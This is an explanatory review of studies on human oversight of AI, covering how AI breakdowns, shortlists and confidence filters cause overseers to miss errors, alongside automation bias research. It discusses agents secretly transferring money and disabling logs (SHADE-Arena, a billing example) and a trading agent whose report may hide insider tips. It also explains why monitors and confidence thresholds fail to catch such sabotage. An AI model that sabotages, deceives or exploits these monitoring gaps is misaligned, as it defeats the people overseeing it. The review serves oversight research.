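It dropped out where human judgement had the most to add. On 85 of the 952 test questions, people without help were right and the AI was wrong. Of these, 28 came from the deception collections, which made up only a fifth of the test. In the tutor conversations, for example, people caught attempts to coax out a researcher's email address that the AI missed, though they missed suspicious links that it caught.

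### Why confidence cannot flag a missing question

The 0.8 threshold was supposed to bring in a person wherever the AI might be wrong. The filter sends the overseer every question on the AI's list whose confidence score is below 0.8. A question missing from the list has no score, so the filter cannot send it, even if all the listed scores are perfectly accurate. In the billing case, the AI could correctly report 95% confidence in each of its eight answers, and the filter would send the overseer nothing.

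The share of subtasks sent to people was therefore a misleading sign of safety. In SHADE-Arena, the collection of work records that included the secret transfer of money, GPT-5-mini produced 13.3 subtasks per record and sent only 2.3% of them to people. A manager who saw so few doubtful subtasks would probably conclude that the AI had the job under control.

Splitting a question can also hide doubt about it. Xu and colleagues chose these questions because the AI was less confident about them than about others in the same collection. After the split, GPT-5-mini answered four-fifths of the subtasks itself, with an average confidence of 0.94. The two findings may be consistent, since an AI can be unsure whether a record contains sabotage and still be sure what is in column C. But after the split, the filter applied only to questions like the one about column C.

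Filtering by the AI's confidence in its answer to the whole question would have failed too, for a different reason. Xu and colleagues compared 39 ways of measuring confidence and found that none distinguished right answers from wrong ones on the deception transcripts. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one would have had the higher confidence only about half the time.

Steps were also missing in tasks other than deception. For some logic puzzles, GPT-5-mini translated each person's statement into formal logic with a confidence of 1.00 but left out the central task of working out which statements could be true together.

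Xu and colleagues suggest telling the AI what kind of task it is splitting, so that a deception task always includes a subtask such as checking whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. They also suggest requiring every breakdown to include the step that decides the final answer, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted. The first idea would very likely have prevented the list of gardening subtasks, but it protects only against omissions that someone has foreseen.

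### Whether people deferred to the AI

Even when the right question is on the list, people might defer to the AI's answer. To test this, Xu and colleagues compared questions that the AI alone got right with questions that it got wrong. They counted individual responses, not majority votes.

| Method | Right when the AI was right (46 questions) | Right when the AI was wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
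| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top-2 assistance | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask delegation | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Top-2 assistance helped people a great deal when the AI was right. When it was wrong, their correction rate rose by only 5.3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Because people did no worse on the AI's errors with the suggestions than without them, this asymmetry is not over-reliance in the strict sense, although Xu and colleagues call it that.

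The average hides some harm. On 15 of the 191 low-confidence questions, most people were right without help, but most were wrong after seeing two incorrect suggestions. Some of these questions were tedious, such as long nested true-or-false expressions, and people seem to have used the suggestions as a shortcut. On 18 other questions, most people answered correctly despite seeing two incorrect suggestions. People also tended to fix on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

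Top-2 assistance, which gives the person a shortlist of two answers, had an advantage with deception because the person still had to decide whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. These were yes-or-no questions, so the shortlist couldn't leave out the right answer. Most people got 13 of the 17 deception questions right with this help and nine without it. In several cases they dismissed the behaviour as harmless when working alone, but caught the deception when the AI suggested that something might be wrong.

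Subtask delegation showed no such asymmetry. The score fell by 7.7 points when the AI was right and rose by 1.2 when it was wrong, and either change could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to over-rely on an AI when they answer subtasks without seeing its answers. This result is their study's main evidence against the worry that AI breakdowns make people defer to the AI.

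This evidence is weak, however. The paper describes an interface that showed participants the AI's proposed answer and confidence for each subtask, but its analysis of over-reliance describes them as working without the AI's answers. If they didn't see the answers, they couldn't have deferred to them. The groups were also small, with 59 people in the delegation group and 46 in the top-2 group.

The deception questions also distort the comparison. The AI alone answered 14 of the 17 correctly and delegation answered none, which lowers delegation's score where the AI was right. Without the deception collections, the published figures imply that delegation was right in 52% of responses where the AI was right, compared with 38% for people alone. Where the AI was wrong, the corresponding figures are 21% and 19%. The asymmetry therefore returns, but it does not show that people deferred either.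 GPT-5-mini answered most of the subtasks and wrote every final answer, so its own strengths and weaknesses would produce the same pattern.

### When nothing is missing

A study can show how a breakdown affects people's own judgement only if it lets them give the final verdict. He, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance*, with 233 people and ten factual claims. An AI split each claim into three smaller ones. For example, it split a claim about the General Agreement on Trade in Services into whether the agreement is a treaty, whether its purpose is to extend the trading system to services, and whether all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. A second AI checked each part against Wikipedia and gave an overall verdict.

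One of the researchers checked the breakdowns beforehand and kept only correct ones, so the study does not test what happens when a breakdown leaves out a question. The AI's verdict was wrong on three of the ten claims because it had answered one or two of the parts wrongly. Participants gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The last column of the table shows how often people who started with the right answer kept it when the AI disagreed.

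| What people did | Right when the AI was wrong (3 claims) | Right when the AI was right (7 claims) | Kept a right answer against wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict | 34% | 86% | 73% |
| Judged the whole claim, then saw the AI's verdict and its answer to each part | 24% | 86% | 47% |
| Judged each part, then saw the AI's verdict and its answer to each part | 34% | 80% | 65% |
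| Did the same, and also rated how useful each document was | 32% | 74% | 46% |

Seeing the AI's reasoning in parts made people more likely to give up a right answer. A sound breakdown and one or two correct parts may have made the wrong part look more credible. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of AI agents that write a plan and then carry it out, similarly found that users easily misplaced their trust in an agent when its plan seemed plausible.

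Working through the parts first mostly undid the harm. People who did so were as accurate on the AI's errors as those who saw only a verdict, but less accurate where the AI was right. One true claim had a part that the documents could not settle, and only 50% of those who worked through the parts accepted the claim, compared with 80% of those who saw only the verdict. Rating the documents as well mainly raised people's mental load, though it was meant to make them think harder. These results come from ten claims, and the AI was wrong on only three of them.

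The extra work also doesn't help the overseer notice a missing question. In the billing case, the overseer would have noticed the missing log only by comparing the AI's list with a different one, such as a list they had written before seeing the AI's.

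## Why people follow automated advice that is wrong

The right question on the list helps only if the overseer doubts a wrong answer, such as the false "no" about security settings in one version of the billing case. Psychologists call it automation bias when people give automated advice too much weight and contrary information too little. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits, where computers were taking over more of the monitoring.

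### Two kinds of error in a flight simulator

Automation bias leads to omission errors and commission errors. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, either without checking it against other information or despite information that contradicts it.

*Automation*, Skitka's 1998 report to NASA, describes an experiment that Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in a journal the following year. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick and press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and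 the map were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, or 41%, while students without it missed 0.18, or 3%. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. Students followed 3.92 of them on average, or 65%, and only one student followed none.

Even so, the aid improved overall performance. Students with it responded correctly to 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it, because it helped with the many events it got right. The aid is worth having when all events matter equally, but in oversight one missed act of sabotage can do more harm than a hundred small mistakes.

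The students thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it despite underrating it, so blind faith does not explain these errors. Students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered this question after the flights, so they may have been describing what they had just done.

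In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Some students flew in pairs, some saw the word "Verify" next to every instruction, and some learned in training that they had to verify instructions. None of this made a detectable difference. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but had no effect on omission errors. This is probably because an instruction on the screen reminds people to be careful, and nothing reminds them when the aid misses an event. In the billing case, a second overseer who read the same eight answers would probably add less protection than a manager might hope.

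### Looking without taking in

The students may have followed wrong instructions because they never looked at the gauges, or because they looked and ignored what they saw. To find out which, Skitka gave 70 other students a written scenario in which a computer recommended shutting down one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. These students knew how reliable each source was and mostly followed the more reliable one. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), their choices averaged 0.01. Skitka concluded that people in the simulator had failed to check the gauges.

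Another possibility is that students busy with the joystick in the simulator may have glanced at a gauge without registering that it contradicted the aid. In the scenario, the gauge readings were put into words, and the students had to show that they understood them before they chose.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, explain these errors mainly in terms of attention. People with several things to do shift their attention away from whatever a reliable aid seems to be handling. They may then look at evidence that contradicts the aid without taking it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners make these errors, and that instructions and practice do not prevent them.

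If this is right, a company that records which files its overseers open still can't tell whether they are checking. An overseer who has just read that no security setting changed could open the record at action 1,312, skim the line that switches off the log, and move on, and the company's software would count that as a check.

### When skipping the check makes sense

People may also skip a check because it isn't worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They had people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that over-reliance depended on how hard the AI's answer was to check and how much money was at stake.

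In its simplest form, the argument is that a check pays only if

p·d·L > c

where p is the probability that the advice is wrong, d the probability that a check finds the error, L the loss if nobody finds it, and c the cost of the check. Suppose the advice is wrong 5% of the time, a check finds half of the errors, and each check takes two minutes. If an error costs 20 minutes of rework, a check saves 0.05 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.5 minutes on average, so it isn't worth two minutes. If an error costs 200 minutes, a check saves five minutes on average and is worth doing.

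The same overseer may face both of these losses at once. An undetected error might take up 20 minutes of the overseer's time and 200 minutes of the company's. The overseer would then be sensible to skip a check that the company would want done.

Better AI makes this problem worse. If an undetected error loses 200 minutes and a two-minute check catches half of all errors, checking is worthwhile only when the advice is wrong more than 2% of the time. If the AI's error rate then falls from 2.1% to 1.9%, the overseer sensibly stops checking, and the share of items with an undetected error rises from 1.05% to 1.9%. If the AI keeps improving, this share will eventually fall below 1.05% again, but the overseer will be catching none of the remaining errors instead of half of them.

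Sabotage may be much rarer than ordinary mistakes. If it occurs in one record out of 10,000, a two-minute check that finds it half the time is worthwhile only if each case would cause a loss worth more than 40,000 minutes of work, or about 670 hours. Stolen customer payments could easily cost a company more than that, but the overseer would bear little of the loss. The overseer wouldn't learn to check from experience either, because someone who reviewed 100 records a day would receive one sabotaged record every 100 working days and miss half of them.

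Poor attention can also make checking less worthwhile. If 5% of the advice is wrong and each missed error wastes 200 minutes, a two-minute check saves time overall only if it catches more than a fifth of the errors. An overseer who often looks without taking anything in may catch fewer than that, and so have little reason to check. Paying people for accuracy gives them more reason to check, but it won't help much if they keep overlooking what is in front of them.

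### Anchoring among pathologists

In the simulator, people either followed an instruction or didn't. When the advice is a number, they can also move part of the way towards it. Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have seen, even when that number is wrong or irrelevant.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a time limit of ten seconds each.

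In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's number a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier number a weight of 0.55. An expert who first estimated 20% tumour cells and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would end up at about 29%. This can matter for treatment, because one kind of genetic test needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. Under time pressure, the weight on the AI's number rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

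Moving almost halfway toward the AI's estimate can be reasonable. If the AI is about as accurate as the expert and their errors are unrelated, the average of their estimates will usually be more accurate than either one. The experts' average error fell with the AI's help, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But poor AI estimates also swayed the experts, though less strongly.

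The results are less favourable at the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI's help, experts crossed to the AI's side of the threshold. They were right to do so in 29 cases and wrong in 38. Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7% (38 out of 560). This rate probably understates how often experts gave in to bad advice, because the 560 include all the judgements where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start. But some experts would probably have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, and no group made both estimates without the AI to show how often that happens.

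Time pressure did not make these harmful switches more common (there were 19 in each condition), but it made them worse. The experts' average error in these cases was 19 points without a time limit and 28 points with one. These averages are based on very few cases.

More experienced experts relied on the AI less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its number), reliance averaged 0.51 and fell by 0.06 with each higher band of experience, across four bands from under five years to over fifteen. Only two of the 28 experts had less than five years' experience, so the result for the lowest band is uncertain. Experience doesn't always help. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes experienced estate agents whose valuations followed a property's listing price as much as students' did. The agents largely denied that the price had affected them.

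### Giving up "I don't know"

An overseer who can't tell whether a record is safe should be able to say so, because someone else can then investigate. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and chose questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

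In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those who could ask the AI declined 6% of the time. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| How people got the AI's answer | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
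|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request (812 people) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request (812 people) | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| On request, with payment reminders (843 people) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request, with payment reminders (843 people) | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders (853 people) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically, with payment reminders (853 people) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

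People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, rather than only using the AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. In the one experiment that measured confidence, people with AI were also much more confident, averaging 76 out of 100 compared with 30 for those without it when no money was at stake.

Payment helped a little. People asked the AI less often (on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3 in the experiment with reminders), and more of their answers were correct. With reminders, people who had AI also declined more often, but they were still far less willing to decline than people without it, and this cost them money. The published rates for the second row with payment imply that people who could ask the AI lost about 36 cents over six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

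Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI's advice can't be sensible delegation because the advice was usually wrong, but the participants didn't know that. An AI is often a good source of facts about films, so people who are unsure of a detail have reason to prefer its answer to a guess. The experiments are better evidence of how much damage deference can do when an AI fails on a whole class of questions than of whether the participants were being unreasonable. Overseers have less excuse for deferring than people answering film questions, because their job is to consider that the AI may be wrong.

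### Whether people also distrust AI too much

People can defer too much to AI, but they can also over-correct, by changing output that was right or by changing wrong output too much. Making them more sceptical is therefore not always the remedy. One way to look for over-correction is to show people the same output and vary only whether they think it came from an AI.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, all clearly labelled as correct or incorrect, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. Half of the teachers read that the grade came from a colleague, and half that it came from an AI. The suggested grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and a fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct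 and a fair grade was 2. The teachers then gave their own grade.

The teachers did not over-correct the AI. When the suggested grade was too harsh, their own grades were on average 1.4 points from the fair grade if they believed the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the distance from the fair grade was 22% larger with the AI label. When the suggested grade was too lenient, the averages were 1.9 points for the colleague and 1.8 for the AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

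The effort of checking can't explain much of this, because anyone could work out the fair grade in seconds. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a harsh AI as competent and so changed its grade less. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions. It is also unclear how much the suggested grade itself mattered, since no group graded the exercise without one.

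There is better evidence that people sometimes underuse good advice. In an interview from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which fact-checkers saw an AI's estimate of how likely each statement was to be true. When the AI was very confident, the fact-checkers did worse than the AI would have alone. The pathologists also seldom crossed the 25% threshold to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

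These findings are compatible with deference. Suppose a pathologist's own estimate is 20%, the AI's is 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has given the AI too little weight if the true figure is 40%, and too much if it is 20%. Someone who always averages the two estimates will make both errors. Making the pathologist more sceptical in general would reduce the second error but increase the first, so overseers need to get better at telling when the AI is wrong.

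### Deferring to an answer or absorbing a frame

An overseer who suspects that something is wrong with the log may still accept the false "no" and approve the record, deferring to the AI because it probably knows better. Another overseer may approve the record because the possibility of sabotage never occurs to them. This second overseer has absorbed the AI's frame and, unlike the first, has no other explanation to consider.

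The payments in the film experiments give some indication of which is happening. When the AI's answer appeared automatically, payment still raised the share of correct answers from 7% to 14%, so some people must have been able to reach the right answer and set the AI's aside. They probably didn't just look it up, because in that experiment payment made no difference to people without AI. But people without AI were right 27% of the time, so payment closed only about a third of the gap. The remaining gap may exist because people trusted the AI more than their own memory even with money at stake, or because its answer kept their own from coming to mind. Marcoccia and colleagues conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgement, not their capacity to use it. That conclusion fits the part of the gap that payment closed better than it fits the rest.

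The evidence from the estate agents suggests absorption more than deliberate deference. Someone who deliberately defers to a listing price should know that they have done so, and the agents mostly denied it, though some may have been embarrassed to admit it. Even if they did absorb the listing price, their case involved a number, not a list that omitted the question of the property's value.

The simulator is also an imperfect model of cases where the overseer never thinks to ask the question. All the students knew that a gauge might go into the red and that they had to respond when it did, so their omission errors were failures to watch for a known problem. The overseer in the original billing case wasn't watching for changes to the log at all. Deference can't explain that failure, because none of the AI's answers was wrong.

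An experiment could distinguish deferring to the AI from absorbing its way of seeing the problem by withdrawing the advice. After people had accepted a wrong answer, the experimenter would tell them that the AI had picked it at random and ask them to try again. People who had merely deferred should return to the answer they had in mind, while those who had absorbed the AI's view should do worse than a group that never saw the advice. The chess researchers did something similar when they moved the bishop. Rosbach and colleagues, Marcoccia and colleagues, and Goulas and colleagues measured only the answers people gave while the advice was still available.

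## Do evaluators with AI help catch fewer AI errors?

The largest study so far suggests that evaluators with AI help catch fewer AI errors. Shi and colleagues had people judge AI behaviour and factual claims, some with an AI's help and some without, and compared their answers on the same items. People with help were right more often than those without when the AI was right, but less often when it was wrong. Many of the tasks, such as deciding whether an AI agent's record looks suspicious, are closer to an overseer's job than reading tissue images or answering questions about films.

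### Eight tasks and two kinds of help

The study collected 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets, using 416 people recruited online. For each item, three people worked alone, three had one kind of help and three had another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as that group's answer. Shi and colleagues looked for datasets on which a test model scored below 70%, because people can't add much to an AI that is nearly always right. The AI was therefore probably wrong more often than in much ordinary work.

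In top-N assistance, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from Anthropic, gives people up to three likely answers, with a short reason for each. The interface shuffles the answers and hides Sonnet's confidence in them, so that people can't simply choose the one with the highest confidence. The person then gives a final answer.

Iterative subtask delegation gives people a breakdown, which Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, produces in several steps.

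1. Gemini states the overall aim, splits the item into subtasks and explains why each one matters.
2. It answers each subtask several times. Its confidence is the share of those attempts that agree.
3. It fills in the answers it is confident about, which the person can edit, and leaves the others blank.
4. The person fills in the blanks and rates their own confidence.
5. Gemini either splits the unresolved subtasks further or combines the answers into a response for the person to review.

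The explanations in the first step are meant to keep the breakdown connected to the question, since it had lost that connection in Xu and colleagues' deception cases.

The table shows accuracy on the 3,163 items that the researchers set aside for testing.

| What people judged | Items | People alone | With shortlist (Sonnet) | With delegation (Gemini) | Sonnet alone | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
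| Which statements about a culture are true (CulturalBench) | 1,227 | 71% | 72% | 73% | 73% | 67% |
| Whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse (SafeAgentBench) | 511 | 85% | 83% | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| Which of two AI replies a user preferred (Attune) | 412 | 46% | 50% | 45% | 53% | 49% |
| Whether an AI's message is deceptive (Liar's Bench) | 371 | 47% | 42% | 48% | 47% | 43% |
| Facts to look up (FACTS Search) | 240 | 80% | 53% | 77% | 81% | 89% |
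| Reasoning puzzles (BBEH-Safety) | 238 | 40% | 42% | 48% | 49% | 47% |
| Whether an agent's work record is suspicious (SHADE-Arena) | 106 | 61% | 66% | 72% | 69% | 72% |
| Fairness questions from law and medicine (Difference Awareness) | 58 | 38% | 69% | 72% | 84% | 72% |

Delegation no longer failed completely on deception. It raised people's score on the agents' work records from 61% to 72%, though Gemini scored 72% on its own. The largest gains came on the fairness questions, where both models were far better than people. The largest loss came on questions that required looking up facts. Sonnet could search the web when it answered these questions alone, but not when it drew up shortlists for people.

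### Opportunity and risk

Shi and colleagues use "opportunity" for the share of items that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong, because using the person's answer on those items would correct an error. "Risk" is the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong. When people working alone were compared with Sonnet, the opportunity was 12.7% of the 3,957 items and the risk was 15.5%.

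Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the items, and people alone on 62.5%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right on 78.0% (65.3 + 12.7). The gain over the better of the two always equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk, here 12.7 points.

The correction rate is the opportunity divided by the AI's error rate. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of the items and the opportunity was 12.7%, so people alone were right on about 37% of the items Sonnet got wrong. The study also measures how often people are right on the items the AI gets right.

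### How an average hides the loss

With delegation, people's overall accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, but their correction rate fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The published rates work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 items.

| | Right where Gemini was right (634 items) | Right where Gemini was wrong (366 items) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 493 | 132 | 625 |
| People with delegation | 565 | 80 | 645 |

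With AI help, people gained 72 right answers and lost 52, a net gain of 20 on 1,000 items. The 72 gains came on items that Gemini got right by itself, so they were already available from Gemini's own answers. The 52 losses came on items where a person could have corrected Gemini. Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or Gemini would therefore have been right on 766 items before the help and 714 after it.

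The correction rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the shortlist. Accuracy rose by 7.3 points where Sonnet was right, but overall accuracy fell slightly, from 62.5% to 61.7%.

If the AI's help caused these drops, they are over-reliance in the strict sense. Xu and colleagues found no such drop with two suggested answers, perhaps because the AI's wrong suggestions were less convincing on the low-confidence questions they tested.

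The loss could matter for safety. When a detailed plan for the household robot was unsafe, people working alone correctly refused it 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% with the shortlist and 84.9% with delegation. People with help also correctly approved more of the safe plans, so the help may have partly just made them more willing to approve any plan.

This result comes from very few people. Eleven people made all the unassisted judgements about the robot, about 175 each, while 43 people made the same number with delegation, about 45 each. People in the unassisted group therefore had much more practice, which could explain some of the group's advantage.

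### Where the corrections went

The shortlist often contained the right answer, but people rarely chose it. When Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another answer on the list was right, 11% of people who picked from the list chose the right answer on Liar's Bench, and 16% did on Attune. Both tasks have two possible answers, so tossing a coin would have done better. People couldn't see which answer Sonnet preferred, so they weren't deferring to its ranking. Either Sonnet's reasons for the wrong answer were more persuasive, or the items would have misled people without Sonnet's help.

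In one case from Liar's Bench, persuasion seems the better explanation. An AI trading agent bought shares after getting tips from an insider, and it mentioned the tips in its report to its manager. All three people working alone correctly answered that the report was not deceptive. Sonnet's shortlist included the argument that the report was meant to obscure the real basis for the trade. All three people who saw this argument called the report deceptive, though they were less confident than the people who had worked alone.

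With delegation, people mostly reviewed answers that Gemini had already filled in. On CulturalBench, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks. Delegation is meant to direct people to the subtasks where the AI needs their help, but in 86.5% of these sessions Gemini left no subtasks blank.

A case from Attune shows how splitting a task into subtasks can steer people's judgment. Participants chose between two replies to a user who worried that streaming had changed art. Everyone working alone chose reply A, which was correct, but all three people with delegation chose reply B. One of Gemini's subtasks was to decide which reply validated the user's concern with more empathy and detail, and the answer was B with 100% confidence. Another was to decide which reply was better overall, and the answer was B with 80% confidence. A further subtask showed that both replies used the same template text, which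 might have counted against B, but this had no effect.

Delegation can also mislead people when the AI is right. One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director born a set number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but people saw only the subtasks. The three subtasks each started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each led to a different wrong director. Shi and colleagues picked these cases because the help had an unusually large effect, so they show that this can happen, but not how often.

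It isn't clear whether Gemini's questions or its answers did more harm. In the Attune case, one subtask was the original question with an answer filled in, so people could have copied that answer without adopting Gemini's view of the problem. A study could separate the two effects by giving one group the same subtasks with every answer left blank.

### An assisted person as a second check

People alone were a better check on each model than the other model was, even though they were slightly less accurate than either. Sonnet's and Gemini's errors were more strongly correlated with each other (φ = 0.60) than people's errors were with a model's (φ = 0.41). If the correct answer had been chosen whenever either gave it, people and a model together would have reached 78% to 79% accuracy on the test items, compared with 74.9% for the two models together.

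AI help seems to remove this advantage. The published rates imply a φ of about 0.62 between Sonnet and people who had its shortlist, and about 0.68 between Gemini and people who had its breakdown. By this measure, people helped by an AI were no more independent of it than another company's model was.

Other studies find that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time across a large collection of tests. More accurate models did so more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the figure was 87% for legal questions. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on those questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them. An organisation therefore can't easily make up for lost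 human corrections by adding more AI reviewers.

People's errors overlap with an AI's more on some tasks than on others. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a majority vote of 48 experts with specially trained models on 89 research pitches. The experts alone were right on 14.6% of the pitches, the AI alone on 36.0%, and neither on 22.5%. Calculated from these figures, the correlation between their errors (φ) is about 0.03, so the errors were nearly independent. In forecasting, *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found that human and AI errors were positively correlated. Telling the AI to argue against the human view, to correct for human errors or to use different information did not reliably change this.

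### Why choosing between the two answers recovered little

An organisation could collect answers from both the person and the AI and have a program choose between them, which researchers call routing. Picking the person's answer helps on opportunity items, where only the person is right, and hurts on risk items, where only the AI is right. Shi and colleagues tested routing on 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human group. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the program scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the person or the AI alone.

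Some rules helped slightly. Accuracy rose from Sonnet's 67.0% to 67.9% when the program chose between Sonnet and people working alone by comparing how consistent each side's answers were. Perfect choices would have reached 79.1%.

The main obstacle was that confidence didn't predict well enough who was right. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, the right one had the higher stated confidence 73% of the time, compared with 68% for Gemini. For people, the researchers used agreement among the three in place of stated confidence, and the figure was 64%.

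Confident errors were the hardest to correct. On household tasks that the robot should have refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases where people were right. Three people who all agreed could only tie with Sonnet, and the rule settled ties in the AI's favour. A stricter rule used people's answers only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. With Gemini, it used them on 54 of the 3,163 test items and made 15 of 418 possible corrections.

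Shi and colleagues also had an AI read each question and decide whether people or the AI should answer it. This did no better overall. Two versions of this method and the comparison of consistency all missed about the same 59% of possible corrections in the robot, deception and work-record tasks, but only 3% to 4% in the other five tasks. Those first three tasks are the most like an overseer's job.

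Routing also can't fix an error that people stop correcting once they have seen the shortlist. In the insider-trading case, Sonnet's confidence was low enough for the program to use the human answer. The result would have been right if people had worked alone, but wrong if they had seen the shortlist.

### Reasons for caution

Shi and colleagues' comparison is observational, so the groups may have differed in ability or effort. But a weaker group should do worse on all items, whereas people with AI help did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong. This pattern is hard to explain unless the help had some effect.

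When the researchers scored individual answers and gave each dataset equal weight, accuracy where the AI was wrong was still 12.6 points lower with the shortlist and 10.8 points lower with delegation. The fall therefore isn't confined to one large dataset or to the voting method.

The size of the fall is less certain, partly because the study counts the AI as wrong based on the answer the model gave when tested alone, which could differ from the advice people saw. On FACTS and CulturalBench, which supplied 39% of the items, the models could search the web when tested alone, but the assistants people used could not. Some people may therefore have followed bad advice on items where the study counts the AI as right.

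The study can't show whether shortlists or breakdowns are worse for overseers, because Sonnet produced all the shortlists and Gemini all the breakdowns. The participants were crowd workers, who have less training and less at stake than professional overseers. Some answer keys are also doubtful. For example, the SHADE-Arena key seems to record whether the agent's sabotage succeeded rather than whether its behaviour was suspicious.

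Most of delegation's apparent advantage on CulturalBench initially came from an error in how the software read answers, which the researchers later fixed. The software had discarded 25.8% of the unassisted answers because people had formatted them differently, but only 0.08% of the answers with delegation.

### Reviewers who made fewer errors

AI help has worked well in other settings. If a person sued over a debt does not respond, an American court can grant the creditor a default judgment, but it should first check that the papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 66 law students to review such cases with or without an AI. The students had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes for each of 12 cases. For each requirement, the AI recommended "satisfied" or "not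 satisfied" and linked to the quotes and tables in the case file that supported its answer.

Students with the AI were right on about 94% of the requirements, versus 88% without it, so they made about half as many errors. They were also 25.9% faster. The AI helped most clearly when they had to search many pages for a particular fact. For example, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance of the debt.

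Even so, the students relied on some of the AI's mistakes. They caught most of them, but tended to catch slightly fewer than the students without AI did on the same cases. The average still rose because the AI was right about 93% of the time. The change in overall accuracy is

change = a·(change where the AI is right) + (1 − a)·(change where the AI is wrong)

where a is the AI's accuracy. If a is 0.93, a gain of one point where the AI is right makes up for a loss of 13 points where it is wrong. With Gemini's accuracy of 63.4% in Shi and colleagues' study, the same gain makes up for less than two. As an AI improves, average accuracy therefore becomes a worse guide to whether people still catch its errors.

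The court study provides little evidence about the most serious defects, those that should have prevented a judgment, because there were so few. Students with the AI caught nine of 11, and students without it caught eight of 11. The difference was larger when the creditor's request did not match the original complaint. Students with the AI caught 17 of 18 of these mismatches, and those without it caught 11 of 18.

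Model-written critiques are an older form of help. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, asked people to find flaws in summaries. A human writer had planted a flaw in some of the summaries. People found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time when they also saw eight critiques by an AI. They wrote more critiques with help, and about the same share were valid (71%, compared with 73% without help).

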